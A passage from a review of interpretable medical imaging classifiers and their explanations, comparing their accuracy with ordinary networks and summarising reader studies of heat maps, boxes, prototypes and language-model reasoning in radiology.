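The weaknesses of heat maps justify switching to interpretable classifiers only if those classifiers detect disease about as well as ordinary ones and give more dependable explanations. Researchers have compared the accuracy of interpretable and ordinary models on the same patients. They have tested the explanations by altering images or training data and observing how the explanations change.

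### Breast masses and breast cancer risk

Barnett and colleagues compared IAIA-BL, their prototype model for breast masses, with VGG-16, the ordinary network on which they had built it. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, did something similar for the risk of breast cancer. Their black box was Mirai, which estimates from screening mammograms whether a woman will develop cancer within the next five years. The results are AUCs with 95% confidence intervals:

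| Task | Interpretable model | Ordinary model | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of margin | IAIA-BL: 0.951 (0.905–0.996) | VGG-16: 0.947 (0.898–0.996) | 78 images |
| Malignancy of the mass | IAIA-BL: 0.84 (0.74–0.94) | VGG-16: 0.87 (0.82–0.93) | 75 images |
| Cancer within one year | AsymMirai: 0.79 (0.73–0.85) | Mirai: 0.84 (0.79–0.89) | 16,314 patients |
| Cancer within five years | AsymMirai: 0.66 (0.63–0.69) | Mirai: 0.71 (0.68–0.74) | 5,419 patients |

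IAIA-BL matched VGG-16 on margins and was slightly behind on malignancy, but the test sets are so small that a sizeable loss of accuracy could go unnoticed. Radiologists who estimated the chance of malignancy for the same masses, with more information than the models had, reached 0.91. Barnett and colleagues left out 620 of their 1,136 masses, mostly because other tissue obscured the margin, so the comparison covers less than half of the collection. VGG-16 was an old design by 2021, although they gave it an advantage by choosing the version from its training that scored best on the test images.

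The AsymMirai comparison is much larger and shows a real loss of accuracy. The intervals overlap, but both models scored the same women, so a paired test can compare them directly. If the models were equally accurate, a difference this large would arise by chance 0.2% of the time for one-year predictions and less than 0.1% of the time for five-year predictions. An AUC lower by 0.05 means that the model ranks about five more pairs of patients wrongly in every 100.

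Mirai was also a strong baseline. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes a study in which Mirai had a five-year AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.61 for the Tyrer-Cuzick model, an established clinical risk calculator, and 0.63 to 0.65 for four other AI models. The drop in accuracy from Mirai to AsymMirai was therefore about as large as Mirai's lead over the other models. However, Mirai does not perform equally well everywhere. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk in Mexican women* reports a C-index, a measure similar to the AUC, of only 0.63.

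Donnelly and colleagues got the idea for AsymMirai by testing Mirai on mammograms in which one breast mirrored the other. Mirai consistently predicted a low risk, even when the images contained lesions that needed follow-up, so it evidently relied on differences between the two breasts. AsymMirai keeps Mirai's first stage, a ResNet-18 network that turns each image into feature maps, and discards the transformer that follows. It compares matching places in the left and right breasts, finds the area with the largest difference in each of the two standard views, and averages the two differences to get the risk score. Red boxes mark these areas on the mammogram.

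The boxes can reveal a bad reason for a high score. Donnelly and colleagues describe three women without cancer whom AsymMirai rated as moderate or high risk. The boxes suggested that the causes were an implant missing from one view, a badly positioned breast and harmless calcium specks. Mirai correctly rated the first woman as low risk but ranked the other two in the 84th and 95th percentiles, without showing why.

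They also found that AsymMirai reached a three-year AUC of 0.92 among 183 women whose box stayed in nearly the same place from one screening to the next. This result is less impressive than it looks, because they chose the cut-off for "nearly the same place" by examining the same data, and Mirai might also do better on these women, most of whose mammograms had hardly changed.

### When the gap closes

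On knee X-rays, the interpretable model was more accurate than the ordinary one. Koh and colleagues compared several ways of training a concept bottleneck with an ordinary network, and repeated the comparison on photographs of birds:

| Model | Typical error in the knee grade (0 to 3) | Bird species misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, both parts trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Bottleneck, parts trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |
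| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also learned the findings | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The first and third knee figures varied by less than 0.01 between training runs, so random variation in training doesn't explain their order. But the comparison is uneven because the bottleneck learned from ten findings on every X-ray, while the ordinary network learned from the grade alone. The network in the last row was trained on the same labels as the bottleneck but could use the image freely to predict the grade. In this fairer comparison, the best bottleneck was about equally accurate on knees but misclassified 3.7 percentage points more of the birds.

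The knee task suits a bottleneck unusually well because radiologists use findings such as bone spurs to assign the grade. A model that predicts those findings correctly has nearly all the information it needs. Doctors determine whether a breast mass is malignant by biopsy, and the mass's margin is only one clue to the result. IAIA-BL bases its malignancy score on the margin alone, which may explain why it performed slightly worse than VGG-16.

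These results suggest that developers can often recover lost accuracy by adding labels. The knee dataset contains more than 360,000 readings of individual findings. Barnett and colleagues needed a margin label for every mass and detailed markings on 30 images. AsymMirai, which needed no new labels from radiologists, lost accuracy.

Koh and colleagues' ordinary network was a ResNet-18, which is no longer current, but a newer one might not have changed the result much. *KneeFS-Net* (2026) reports nearly equal agreement with the reference grades on 200 knees for DenseNet-121 (0.811), a transformer called Swin-T (0.815) and its own new network (0.819), where 1 is perfect agreement. None of the three is a concept bottleneck, so the test doesn't show how a bottleneck built on a newer network would compare.

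Results on chest X-rays also hint that prototypes need not reduce accuracy. Qiu cites an average AUC of 0.828 on the NIH archive's official test images for CIPL, a prototype model built on DenseNet-121. Published figures for the plain network on the same images range from 0.805 to 0.814. These numbers come from different teams, and Qiu warns that averaging predictions over ten crops of each image, a common technique, can raise a score by about as much as the methods differ. MedicalPatchNet offers a cleaner comparison because it was measured against the same network run on whole images, which it nearly matched.

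Interpretable models built on medical foundation models need the same kind of control: comparison with an ordinary classifier trained on top of the same foundation model. If an interpretable model is compared only with an older classifier and beats it, the improvement may come from the foundation model, which was trained on far more images.

### Similar to the network, different to a person

A prototype model explains its classification by pointing to similarities between patches of the image and learned prototypes. The radiologist sees two patches side by side and assumes that the network matched them because of the features that make them look alike to her. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption with three ProtoPNets trained to recognise birds.

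In their first experiment, they chose a prototype that showed a bird's head and that the network had correctly matched to the head in a new photograph. They then altered the photograph's pixels by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels to make the network match the prototype to a different place. The photograph looked unchanged to a person, and the network still classified the species correctly. But it now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than before.

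Such carefully calculated noise is unlikely to get into a mammogram by accident, so this experiment mainly shows that the network's measure of similarity can differ from a person's. The second experiment is closer to what happens in hospitals. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen when images come from different sources. When they then gave the network an uncompressed photograph of one of these species, its similarity to the prototype dropped sharply, although people could barely see a difference.

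The network had evidently learned to use traces of the compression as a shortcut, but its explanation still showed two matching bird parts, with no sign of the shortcut. A mammography model could similarly learn to rely on the image quality of one hospital's scanner. The radiologist would see two spiculated margins and have no reason to suspect that the match depended partly on the scanner. Training on altered images made the networks more robust to such changes but reduced their accuracy.

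### The patch on the screen

The box around the matching patch can mislead too, because a cell in a deep network can depend on pixels far outside the box. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* by searching for changes outside the box that would weaken the match. These changes left the pixels inside the box untouched, but they reduced the similarity to ProtoPNet's best-matching prototype by 23.7% on average and lowered accuracy on bird photographs from 76.4% to 68.2%.

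In the earlier toy model for breast masses, a drop of that size would lower the malignant similarity from 2.40 to 1.83 and the probability of malignancy from 96% to 92%, even though the patch on the screen had not changed. Sacha and colleagues looked for the most damaging changes, so ordinary differences between images would usually have less effect.

They also found a good remedy. During training, they ran each image through the network a second time with everything outside the matching region hidden, and penalised the network if the similarities changed. They also covered random parts of the training images. The similarity then fell by only 1.7% in the same test, and accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed at 76.5%. The second run made training about 40% longer. With these changes, the evidence comes from the matching region, at least for birds, but the network may still match two patches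 for a reason no person would recognise.

Drawing the patch introduces another error. The software enlarges ProtoPNet's coarse grid of similarity scores, as is done with a Grad-CAM map, and outlines the area with the highest values. This outline is a post-hoc explanation of where the similarity score came from, even though the score itself is part of the model's computation.

Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, checked these pictures by deleting the pixels they marked as most important. They tested ProtoPNet and a related model, ProtoTree, which compares an image with one prototype after another along the branches of a decision tree. When they deleted up to 2% of a bird photograph, ProtoTree's similarity stayed at 95% of its original value on average, so the enlarged grid had mostly marked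 the wrong pixels. When they instead chose the pixels with PRP, which traces the similarity score back through the network's layers, the average fell to 65%.

The usual picture also made the model look worse than it was. More than half of ProtoTree's patches (51.9%) seemed to show the background instead of the bird, compared with 0.5% under PRP. The difference was small for ProtoPNet, whose bird photographs the team had cropped closely. Similarly, a radiologist could reject a sound match because the box was beside the lesion. Xu-Darme and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the enlarged grid hid a real shortcut, the model's use of a watermark in the image.

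IAIA-BL enlarges its grid of 14 by 14 cells in the same way. The earlier finding that 94% of the highlighted area lay within the lesion refers to this enlarged map, not to the pixels that produced the similarity. On a stricter test, 41% of the highlighted area lay on the part of the margin that the radiologist had marked, compared with 21% for Grad-CAM on VGG-16.

### What a concept value can hide

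A concept bottleneck explains a diagnosis with named findings instead of pictures, but its score for "spiculation" can carry information about the diagnosis that is unrelated to spiculation. Researchers call this leakage.

Suppose a model outputs a spiculation value between 0 and 1, and counts anything above 0.5 as "spiculated". Of 100 masses with values above 0.5, 50 are cancers and 50 are harmless. The model gives every cancer a value of 0.93 and every harmless mass 0.63. In this model, 0.63 therefore means that the mass is harmless, but a radiologist would take it to mean that the spicules are doubtful. If the radiologist confirms the spicules are present and corrects the value to 1, the diagnosis may switch to cancer, even though half of the spiculated masses are harmless.

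*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

In this formula, y is the diagnosis, c is the yes-or-no version of the finding and ĉ is its exact value. H is the remaining uncertainty about the diagnosis in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. In the example, knowing only that a mass is "spiculated" leaves one bit of uncertainty and knowing the exact value leaves none, so the leakage is one bit. This strict definition would also count useful information as leakage, for example if 0.93 meant that the spicules were more pronounced and masses with more pronounced spicules were more often cancerous.

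*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) reports an experiment in which models used two concepts, "this is a 4" and "this is a 5", to decide whether handwritten digits were odd or even. None of the images showed a 4 or a 5, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no" and they should have been useless. Yet a model that received the exact numerical score for each concept was more accurate than one that received only yes or no.

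This can happen unintentionally. A 3 may look slightly more like a 5 than an 8 does, so the two digits get slightly different values for "this is a 5", and the second part of the model can learn to use such differences. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) shows that a model can predict with high accuracy even from concepts that have no content.

Leakage also makes the accuracy results for bottlenecks harder to interpret. When Koh and colleagues trained both parts together, the model could adjust its concept values to improve the final answer, and it misclassified 19.9% of the birds. When they trained the second part on the true concepts, so that it could not learn to use hidden signals, the model misclassified 24.0%. Some of the first version's extra accuracy may therefore have come from concept values that no longer quite matched their names.

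A model can predict every finding correctly and still have this problem, as in the example, where every value falls on the correct side of 0.5. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a more direct test. It ranks the findings by how closely their true values are related to the diagnosis, then tries to predict the diagnosis from the least related ones. If the model's values for those findings predict it better than the true values do, they must contain extra information. A developer can run this test before release, but it needs images with expert labels for every finding.

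### Attempts to stop the leak

One remedy is to pass on only "yes" or "no", which removes the difference between 0.63 and 0.93 but also discards information about how pronounced a finding is. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that leakage may remain a problem whatever form the values take. Making the concepts statistically independent did not fully prevent it either, because one value could still encode several concepts.

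*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) fixes in advance which concepts belong to which diagnosis, so the model has no second part that could learn to decode hidden signals. Two diagnoses with the same concepts must get equal scores, so only the listed concepts can separate diagnoses. The paper argues that this design eliminates leakage from the exact concept values, but the design does not guarantee that the model computed "spiculated" from the spicules.

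Training IAIA-BL's margin scores before its malignancy formula was a similar precaution, and the formula has only three weights, so it can decode little extra information from the scores. This is probably the best protection among the medical models described here, but it may have reduced accuracy on malignancy.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that a list of findings is rarely complete and that forcing the model to rely on it alone can greatly reduce accuracy. A breast model that uses only margins, for instance, must ignore suspicious calcium specks. Some developers therefore add a path that lets information bypass the named findings. The model may then detect more cancers, but a radiologist who corrects a finding changes only part of the score and cannot inspect the rest.

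### What the design guarantees

An inherently interpretable model guarantees that the displayed parts produce the score, which a heat map often does not. A radiologist could calculate IAIA-BL's probability from its similarities and weights. But the guarantee doesn't cover the deep network that computes the similarities or concept values, and nothing in the design ensures that these values mean what a clinician takes them to mean. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that prototype models built on such networks are not really explainable by design. They also warn against ranking these models by accuracy alone, because this could favour features that people cannot understand.

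A clinician could easily misread a correct explanation from AsymMirai. The model makes a simple comparison between the left and right breasts, as radiologists do, but it compares the internal values of a ResNet-18. Donnelly and colleagues note that its measure is not equivalent to what radiologists call asymmetry in their reports. Donnelly called the model's reasoning easy to understand in a press release from RSNA, the radiology society that published the study, but a radiologist who sees no asymmetry inside the red box cannot tell whether the model has made a mistake or detected something invisible.

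Researchers can check some of these meanings without human readers. *FunnyNodules* (2025) provides artificial images of lung nodules whose attributes are known exactly, so a developer can test whether the prototype chosen for an attribute has the right value. Testing whether people understand the explanations is a separate task, and the best-known test comes from outside medicine. In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues showed members of the public explanations from Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree for photographs of birds and everyday objects. The explanations made people more inclined to trust a prediction even when it was wrong, and did not help them enough to tell right predictions from wrong ones. People's judgments of which patches were similar also often differed from those of the prototype models.

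Clinicians know far more about their images than the public knows about birds, so they might do better, but they might also be quicker to supply a medical reason for a match that has none. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), an experienced radiologist gave feedback on ProtoPNet's explanations for breast masses. One expert can identify a prototype that makes no medical sense, but this feedback doesn't show whether the explanations would help radiologists catch more of the model's errors. Barnett and colleagues left reader studies of IAIA-BL to future work, but Djoumessi and colleagues tested their patch model for diabetic eye disease with ophthalmologists.

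## Do explanations help clinicians tell correct advice from wrong advice?

Djoumessi and colleagues' test was a reader study, in which clinicians interpret images under controlled conditions, with and without a particular kind of help. Other teams have run reader studies of heat maps, hand-drawn boxes, prototype comparisons and written reasons. According to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), such evidence is still scarce because most studies in the field evaluate algorithms on their own. Several existing reader studies also have designs that can't show whether an explanation helps clinicians spot wrong advice.

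### What a fair test needs

To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers need to give two groups the same advice and show the explanation to only one of them. They can add a third group that gets no advice to test whether the software helps at all, but this group cannot replace the one that gets unexplained advice. If radiologists who see a flag and a heat map do better than those who see neither, the flag alone may have made the difference.

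The results for correct and wrong advice also have to be separate. An explanation can raise accuracy by making clinicians better judges of the advice, or simply by persuading them to accept more of it. These made-up figures are for a classifier that is right about 90 of 100 patients:

| What clinicians see | Right diagnoses when the advice is correct (of 90) | Right diagnoses when the advice is wrong (of 10) | Overall accuracy |
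|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 81 | 5 | 86% |
| Advice with a persuasive explanation | 87 | 2 | 89% |
| Advice with an explanation that exposes errors | 81 | 8 | 89% |

Both explanations raise accuracy to 89%, but the persuasive one also increases over-reliance, which means accepting a machine's suggestion when it is wrong. A study that reported only accuracy (the last column) would make the two look equally good.

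The test must include enough wrong advice to measure its effect. Suppose each group has 20 clinicians who each read 50 images, and the advice is wrong for 10% of the images. Each group then makes 100 decisions under wrong advice. If about half of those decisions are right, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is 14 percentage points, even before accounting for repeated decisions by the same clinician. Researchers can add more wrong advice, but people who see a tool fail half the time soon learn to ignore it and may not behave like users of a dependable product.

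Clinicians who read the same image twice may do better the second time because they remember it or have had time to reconsider. A control group that reads the images twice without the explanation would show how much of the gain comes from repetition.

### Heat maps from deliberately biased models

A randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023) meets most of these conditions. Its 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read short case descriptions with chest X-rays of patients in acute respiratory failure, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting obstruction of the airways). Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

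The team then randomly assigned them to see a model's predictions either alone or with heat maps. Each clinician got three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that the team had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The table shows how accuracy changed from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points:

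| | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heat maps reduced the damage in the bottom row by an estimated 2.3 points, about a fifth, with a 95% confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. They should have prevented much of the damage if they let clinicians catch a model that relies on the wrong cue. The upper end of the interval would undo nearly two-thirds of the damage, so the experiment does not prove that heat maps are useless against bias. However, clinicians who had them still did much worse with the biased model than with no AI.

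Radiologists might have noticed more, since they know better than other clinicians which parts of an X-ray are relevant to each diagnosis. The kind of bias also matters, because a patient's age, for example, has no single location on an X-ray. A faithful heat map of a model that relies on age could still mark ordinary anatomy.

The lung lesion experiment that Hatherley and colleagues cite is more encouraging, because radiologists were more accurate with heat maps. But either of the explanations in the made-up example could produce such an average gain.

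### Boxes compared with prototypes

In 2022, a team based mainly at Johns Hopkins University compared two kinds of explanation in an experiment with 220 American physicians, most of them still in training. Of these, 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician studied eight chest X-rays and, after each one, saw advice that the team said came from an AI assistant as good as experts. A panel of radiologists had actually written the advice for an earlier study. Six of the eight suggestions were correct and two were wrong, arranged at random.

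One group saw boxes around the regions that supposedly informed the advice. The other saw the patient's X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the assistant had found the two similar. The researchers call the boxes "local" explanations and the comparisons "global" ones, but both explain a single case. Each comparison concerned one patient's image and one prediction, so a physician could not learn from it how the assistant worked in general.

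| | Boxes | Prototype comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with correct advice | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |
| Average time spent on correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |

When the advice was wrong, the physicians got about three-quarters of the diagnoses wrong, whichever explanation they saw. Some of these X-rays were difficult anyway, but the advice clearly mattered. For one patient with a left pneumothorax, 144 of 155 physicians were right after correct advice, compared with 11 of 58 after advice that suggested pneumonia.

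Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers measured this as agreement with the advice per second of consideration and call it "reliance without verification". This suggests the boxes worked partly by persuasion. The physicians did not seem to notice, since the kind of explanation did not significantly affect how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnosis. This is a reason to be cautious about the surveys of which explanations clinicians want.

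The assistant's stated confidence was a random number between 65% and 94%, unrelated to whether the advice was right, but it still changed the effect of the explanations. When the advice was correct, boxes worked better than prototypes among the non-radiologists only if the stated confidence was high, and among the radiologists only if it was low. The researchers suggest that boxes shown with high confidence particularly swayed the non-radiologists, while the radiologists were particularly sceptical of prototypes shown with low confidence.

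The study tested explanations at about their best, which limits what it shows about real software. Three radiologists drew the boxes and chose the examples, and they made the boxes tighter when the stated confidence was higher. Grad-CAM's maps are far coarser than these boxes and often miss the disease, and a real prototype network may match two images for reasons nobody can see.

The other limitation is that every physician saw an explanation. Unexplained advice might have led to higher or lower accuracy than either version, so the experiment can't show that boxes are better than no explanation. An earlier study led by Susanne Gaube partly addresses this. Morton's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that internal and emergency physicians read chest X-rays significantly better when the advice came with annotations on the image. Radiologists became more confident,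 but their improvement was not statistically significant. All the advice in that comparison was correct, so it could not reveal over-reliance.

### Working out the trade-off

A hospital that had to choose between the boxes and the prototypes would need to know how often the software is right. If p is that proportion, the expected accuracy of its physicians is

p × (accuracy with correct advice) + (1 − p) × (accuracy with wrong advice)

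For software that is right 75% of the time, as in the experiment, the weighted average is 75.5% with boxes (0.75 × 92.8 + 0.25 × 23.6) and 70.5% with prototypes (0.75 × 85.3 + 0.25 × 26.1).

| How often the software is right | Boxes | Prototype comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40.9% | 40.9% |
| 50% | 58.2% | 55.7% |
| 75% | 75.5% | 70.5% |
| 90% | 85.9% | 79.4% |

Boxes add 7.5 points when the advice is correct and subtract 2.5 when it is wrong, so they help on balance when more than 25% of the advice is correct. Most software would exceed that threshold. Even in Chapagai and colleagues' worst case, 34% of the classifier's flags were right.

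This calculation weights all errors equally. If the hospital instead counts an error after wrong advice as w times as bad as an error after correct advice, boxes are better only when 7.5p is greater than 2.5(1 − p)w. At 75% accuracy, prototypes are better only if the hospital counts errors after wrong advice as more than nine times as bad.

A weight that large is unlikely to apply to all errors, but the consequences for patients do vary that much between diagnoses. When the advice was correct, boxes helped most with a rib fracture (64% accuracy with boxes, 46% without) and a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach bulges into the chest (97% with boxes, 80% without). Neither is usually an emergency. A pneumothorax on the right is far more dangerous, and accuracy for it was 97% in both groups. A fair comparison would weight each error by its consequences for the patient, but an experiment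 with eight X-rays is too small for that.

Errors that follow wrong advice are also more worrying because they may be harder for a second reader to catch. A colleague who reads the film next may catch a mistake the first physician made independently, but if both see the same wrong suggestion with the same convincing box, both may make the same mistake.

The size of the loss under wrong advice is also very uncertain. The estimate comes from 429 decisions, and treating them as independent gives a 95% interval for boxes from about 11 points worse than prototypes to about 6 points better. If the loss were really 11 points, the software would have to be right about 59% of the time before boxes did better overall. Clinicians did better with boxes on four of the eight X-rays and with prototypes on the other four. The researchers acknowledge that they may have had too few cases of wrong advice to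 detect a difference.

### Melanoma and diabetic eye disease

Chanda and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2024) tested explanations phrased in the terms dermatologists use. Their system distinguished melanomas from harmless moles, named the features that supported its diagnosis and highlighted them on the image. More than 100 dermatologists judged lesions first without help, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with its explanations as well.

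The dermatologists' accuracy, averaged over melanomas and moles, rose from about 66% to about 72% when they saw only the system's diagnosis. Adding the explanations raised it to about 73%, which was not a statistically significant further increase. The explanations did significantly increase the dermatologists' confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the system.

Greater trust helps if clinicians would otherwise ignore correct advice. But when trust rises and accuracy doesn't, there is no sign that clinicians have become better at judging when to trust the advice. The main results combine correct and wrong advice, so they don't show whether the explanations made the dermatologists more selective about which advice they trusted.

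Djoumessi and colleagues' study of diabetic eye disease is the best evidence that an inherently interpretable model can help clinicians. Ophthalmologists screened retinal photographs without AI, with the model's prediction, and with the prediction plus the model's boxes around suspicious patches. They screened faster and were more accurate on difficult decisions when the support included the boxes.

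Boxes suit this task because an ophthalmologist can usually see whether a small patch of retina contains a lesion. A clinician can't check a Grad-CAM map that covers a quarter of a lung as quickly. But boxes can only draw attention to lesions that the model found, so the ophthalmologist would have to search the rest of the retina without help to find any it missed.

The study also does not prove that the ophthalmologists benefited because the boxes were faithful. Accurate boxes from an ordinary network might have helped just as much. To test that, researchers would have to show clinicians faithful and unfaithful boxes that looked equally plausible.

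### Before and after the heat map

Some studies have each clinician read the same image before and after seeing an explanation. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, did this with 40 radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays, and 54 radiography students. Participants looked for fractures and other abnormalities in arms and hands. For each image, they gave an answer, saw a heat map and answered again. They saw the classifier's diagnosis and confidence only later.

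The classifier had done well on its test images but gave correct advice on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. On one examination that showed an abnormality, it was wrong with 99.3% confidence.

| Participants' accuracy | Before any AI | After the heat map | After the stated diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Classifier wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

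The heat map did not improve accuracy when the classifier was right, and accuracy fell by 3.5 points after readers saw the heat map when the classifier was wrong. A second look at an image would normally help a little, so repetition probably did not cause the drop. On examinations that showed an abnormality, average accuracy for students and radiographers fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after the heat map, a statistically significant decline. Students changed their minds more often than qualified radiographers did.

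When the classifier was right, the stated diagnosis, rather than the heat map, helped the participants. Part of that improvement may have come from seeing more views, because they judged single images before and after the heat map but a whole examination with several views by the time they saw the diagnosis.

Showing the map before the diagnosis is unusual and may have made the map harder to use. A bright patch on a wrist could mean that the classifier had detected a fracture there or that the area had contributed to a finding of no fracture. The test conditions were also poor, since each participant saw only three examinations and 43% used a mobile phone. These results are evidence against showing a heat map on its own, but weaker evidence about a map that accompanies a clear diagnosis.

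Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026) report a much more favourable result in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*. Three radiologists read 912 images from CT scans without help and then read them again with Grad-CAM heat maps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, which means a radiologist went from about 30 mistakes in 912 images to about one, and they took about 25% less time.

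Reading the images twice could explain some or all of this. People usually read a familiar image faster, and a radiologist who was unsure the first time has a chance to reconsider. If a second reading without heat maps would have corrected 20 of the 30 mistakes, for example, it would have raised accuracy to 98.9%, and the maps would account for only one more percentage point. Nady and colleagues describe no control group that read the images twice without maps, and no interval between the readings that would let memories fade.

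The radiologists also never read the images with the classifier's answer but no map. A bright spot over a nodule shows that the classifier found something suspicious, so the map may have helped simply by conveying a nearly perfect prediction. The classifier made seven errors on its own test set, which also had 912 images. If the radiologists read those same images, they received hardly any wrong advice that the maps could have exposed. The test images came from only 24 patients, so many of them would have shown different slices of the same chest.

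### How much individual readers vary

A small Japanese study had a better design for repeated readings. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists look for lung nodules on 180 chest X-rays, once with boxes marking possible nodules and once without, at least two weeks apart. The researchers placed the boxes themselves. Some were correct, some nodules had no box, and some healthy lungs had a false box over a structure such as a nipple shadow or overlapping ribs. The researchers told the radiologists only that the boxes had a sensitivity and specificity of 80%.

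The table shows each radiologist's accuracy without boxes and then with them:

| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule with a correct box (96 films) | 69.8% → 83.3% | 82.3% → 99.0% | 63.5% → 85.4% |
| Nodule with no box (12 films) | 58.3% → 66.7% | 66.7% → 16.7% | 41.7% → 58.3% |
| Healthy lungs with a false box (12 films) | 100% → 91.7% | 58.3% → 16.7% | 100% → 83.3% |

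All three radiologists read films more accurately when the boxes were correct. Practice can't explain the improvement, because they did the readings with boxes first. Radiologist 2 scored nearly perfectly on the films with correct boxes, but followed the boxes almost everywhere and was right about only two of the 12 healthy films with false boxes. The other two radiologists got one and two fewer of those 12 films right with the boxes than without them.

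With only 12 films in each row of the table, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference between the readers is too large to ignore. One radiologist can treat the display as a prompt to check the film, while another follows it as an instruction. An average over many readers could hide the few who stop checking, for whom wrong advice is most dangerous.

The radiologists took 4.9 seconds longer on average to read films with correct boxes. Eye tracking showed that their eyes reached the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner, but they then spent longer on it and looked at more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues did not analyse eye movements for false boxes, so it is unknown whether Radiologist 2 examined those areas carefully and was still misled. The box was both the advice and the explanation, and the study had no condition with a flag but no box, so the effects of the two cannot be separated.

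### Reasons in words

Researchers have also tested the written reasons that language models give for a diagnosis. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested several formats of these explanations on 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a brief description and one or two CT or MRI images, typing each diagnosis rather than choosing from a list.

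The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group of 24 had no AI. The other three received advice from GPT-4, an older language model, and the researchers left its mistakes in. Each of these groups saw either a short answer with little or no reasoning (24 radiologists), a ranked list of five diagnoses with a brief justification for each (30), or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis (23).

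| | Short answer | Five diagnoses | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| How often they followed a correct diagnosis | 81.2–90.1% | 75.0–87.7% | 90.8–94.0% |
| How often they followed a wrong diagnosis | 25.0–30.6% | 63.3–80.0% | 30.4% |

(The ranges cover cases in which GPT-4's reasoning was sound and cases in which it was flawed. The step-by-step version never gave sound reasoning for a wrong diagnosis.)

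Only the step-by-step group was significantly more accurate than the group without AI. It was also 7.2 points more accurate than the short-answer group (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help physicians recognise and override mistakes.

The bottom row of the table supports that conclusion only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw a short answer. They did better than the short-answer group because they accepted more of the correct advice and because the advice they received was better. GPT-4 diagnosed one more patient in 20 correctly when it reasoned step by step, which could by itself raise a radiologist's accuracy by up to 5 points, a large part of the 7.2-point difference.

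Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and the reasoning were correct, the step-by-step group's odds of a right answer were still about 1.7 times those of the short-answer group. When they included only the patients for whom all three versions were right or all three were wrong, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. The second analysis leaves out the patients for whom the format made the most difference to the advice, so neither result is decisive.

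Another result suggests that the radiologists may not have examined the reasoning closely. In the step-by-step group, they accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was flawed (94.0%) than when it was sound (90.8%). If they had judged the advice mainly by checking the argument, flawed arguments should have made them more hesitant. They may have recognised the diagnosis on their own and skimmed the rest.

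The list of five diagnoses did surprisingly badly, given that doctors learn to consider alternatives this way. Its first suggestion was wrong more often than in the other formats, and radiologists followed it most of the time even when it was wrong. The researchers suspect that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. The radiologists found all the formats about equally helpful, which again shows that such ratings are a poor guide to accuracy.

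### Persuasive reasons for wrong diagnoses

A team at Seoul National University Hospital examined the quality of the written reasons in an August 2026 *Radiology* study. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers evaluated 100 chest cases with help from one of two language models. GPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time, while GPT-4o worked from the images themselves and was right 27% of the time. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* adds that the readers first interpreted the cases without help and the team then assigned the models at random.

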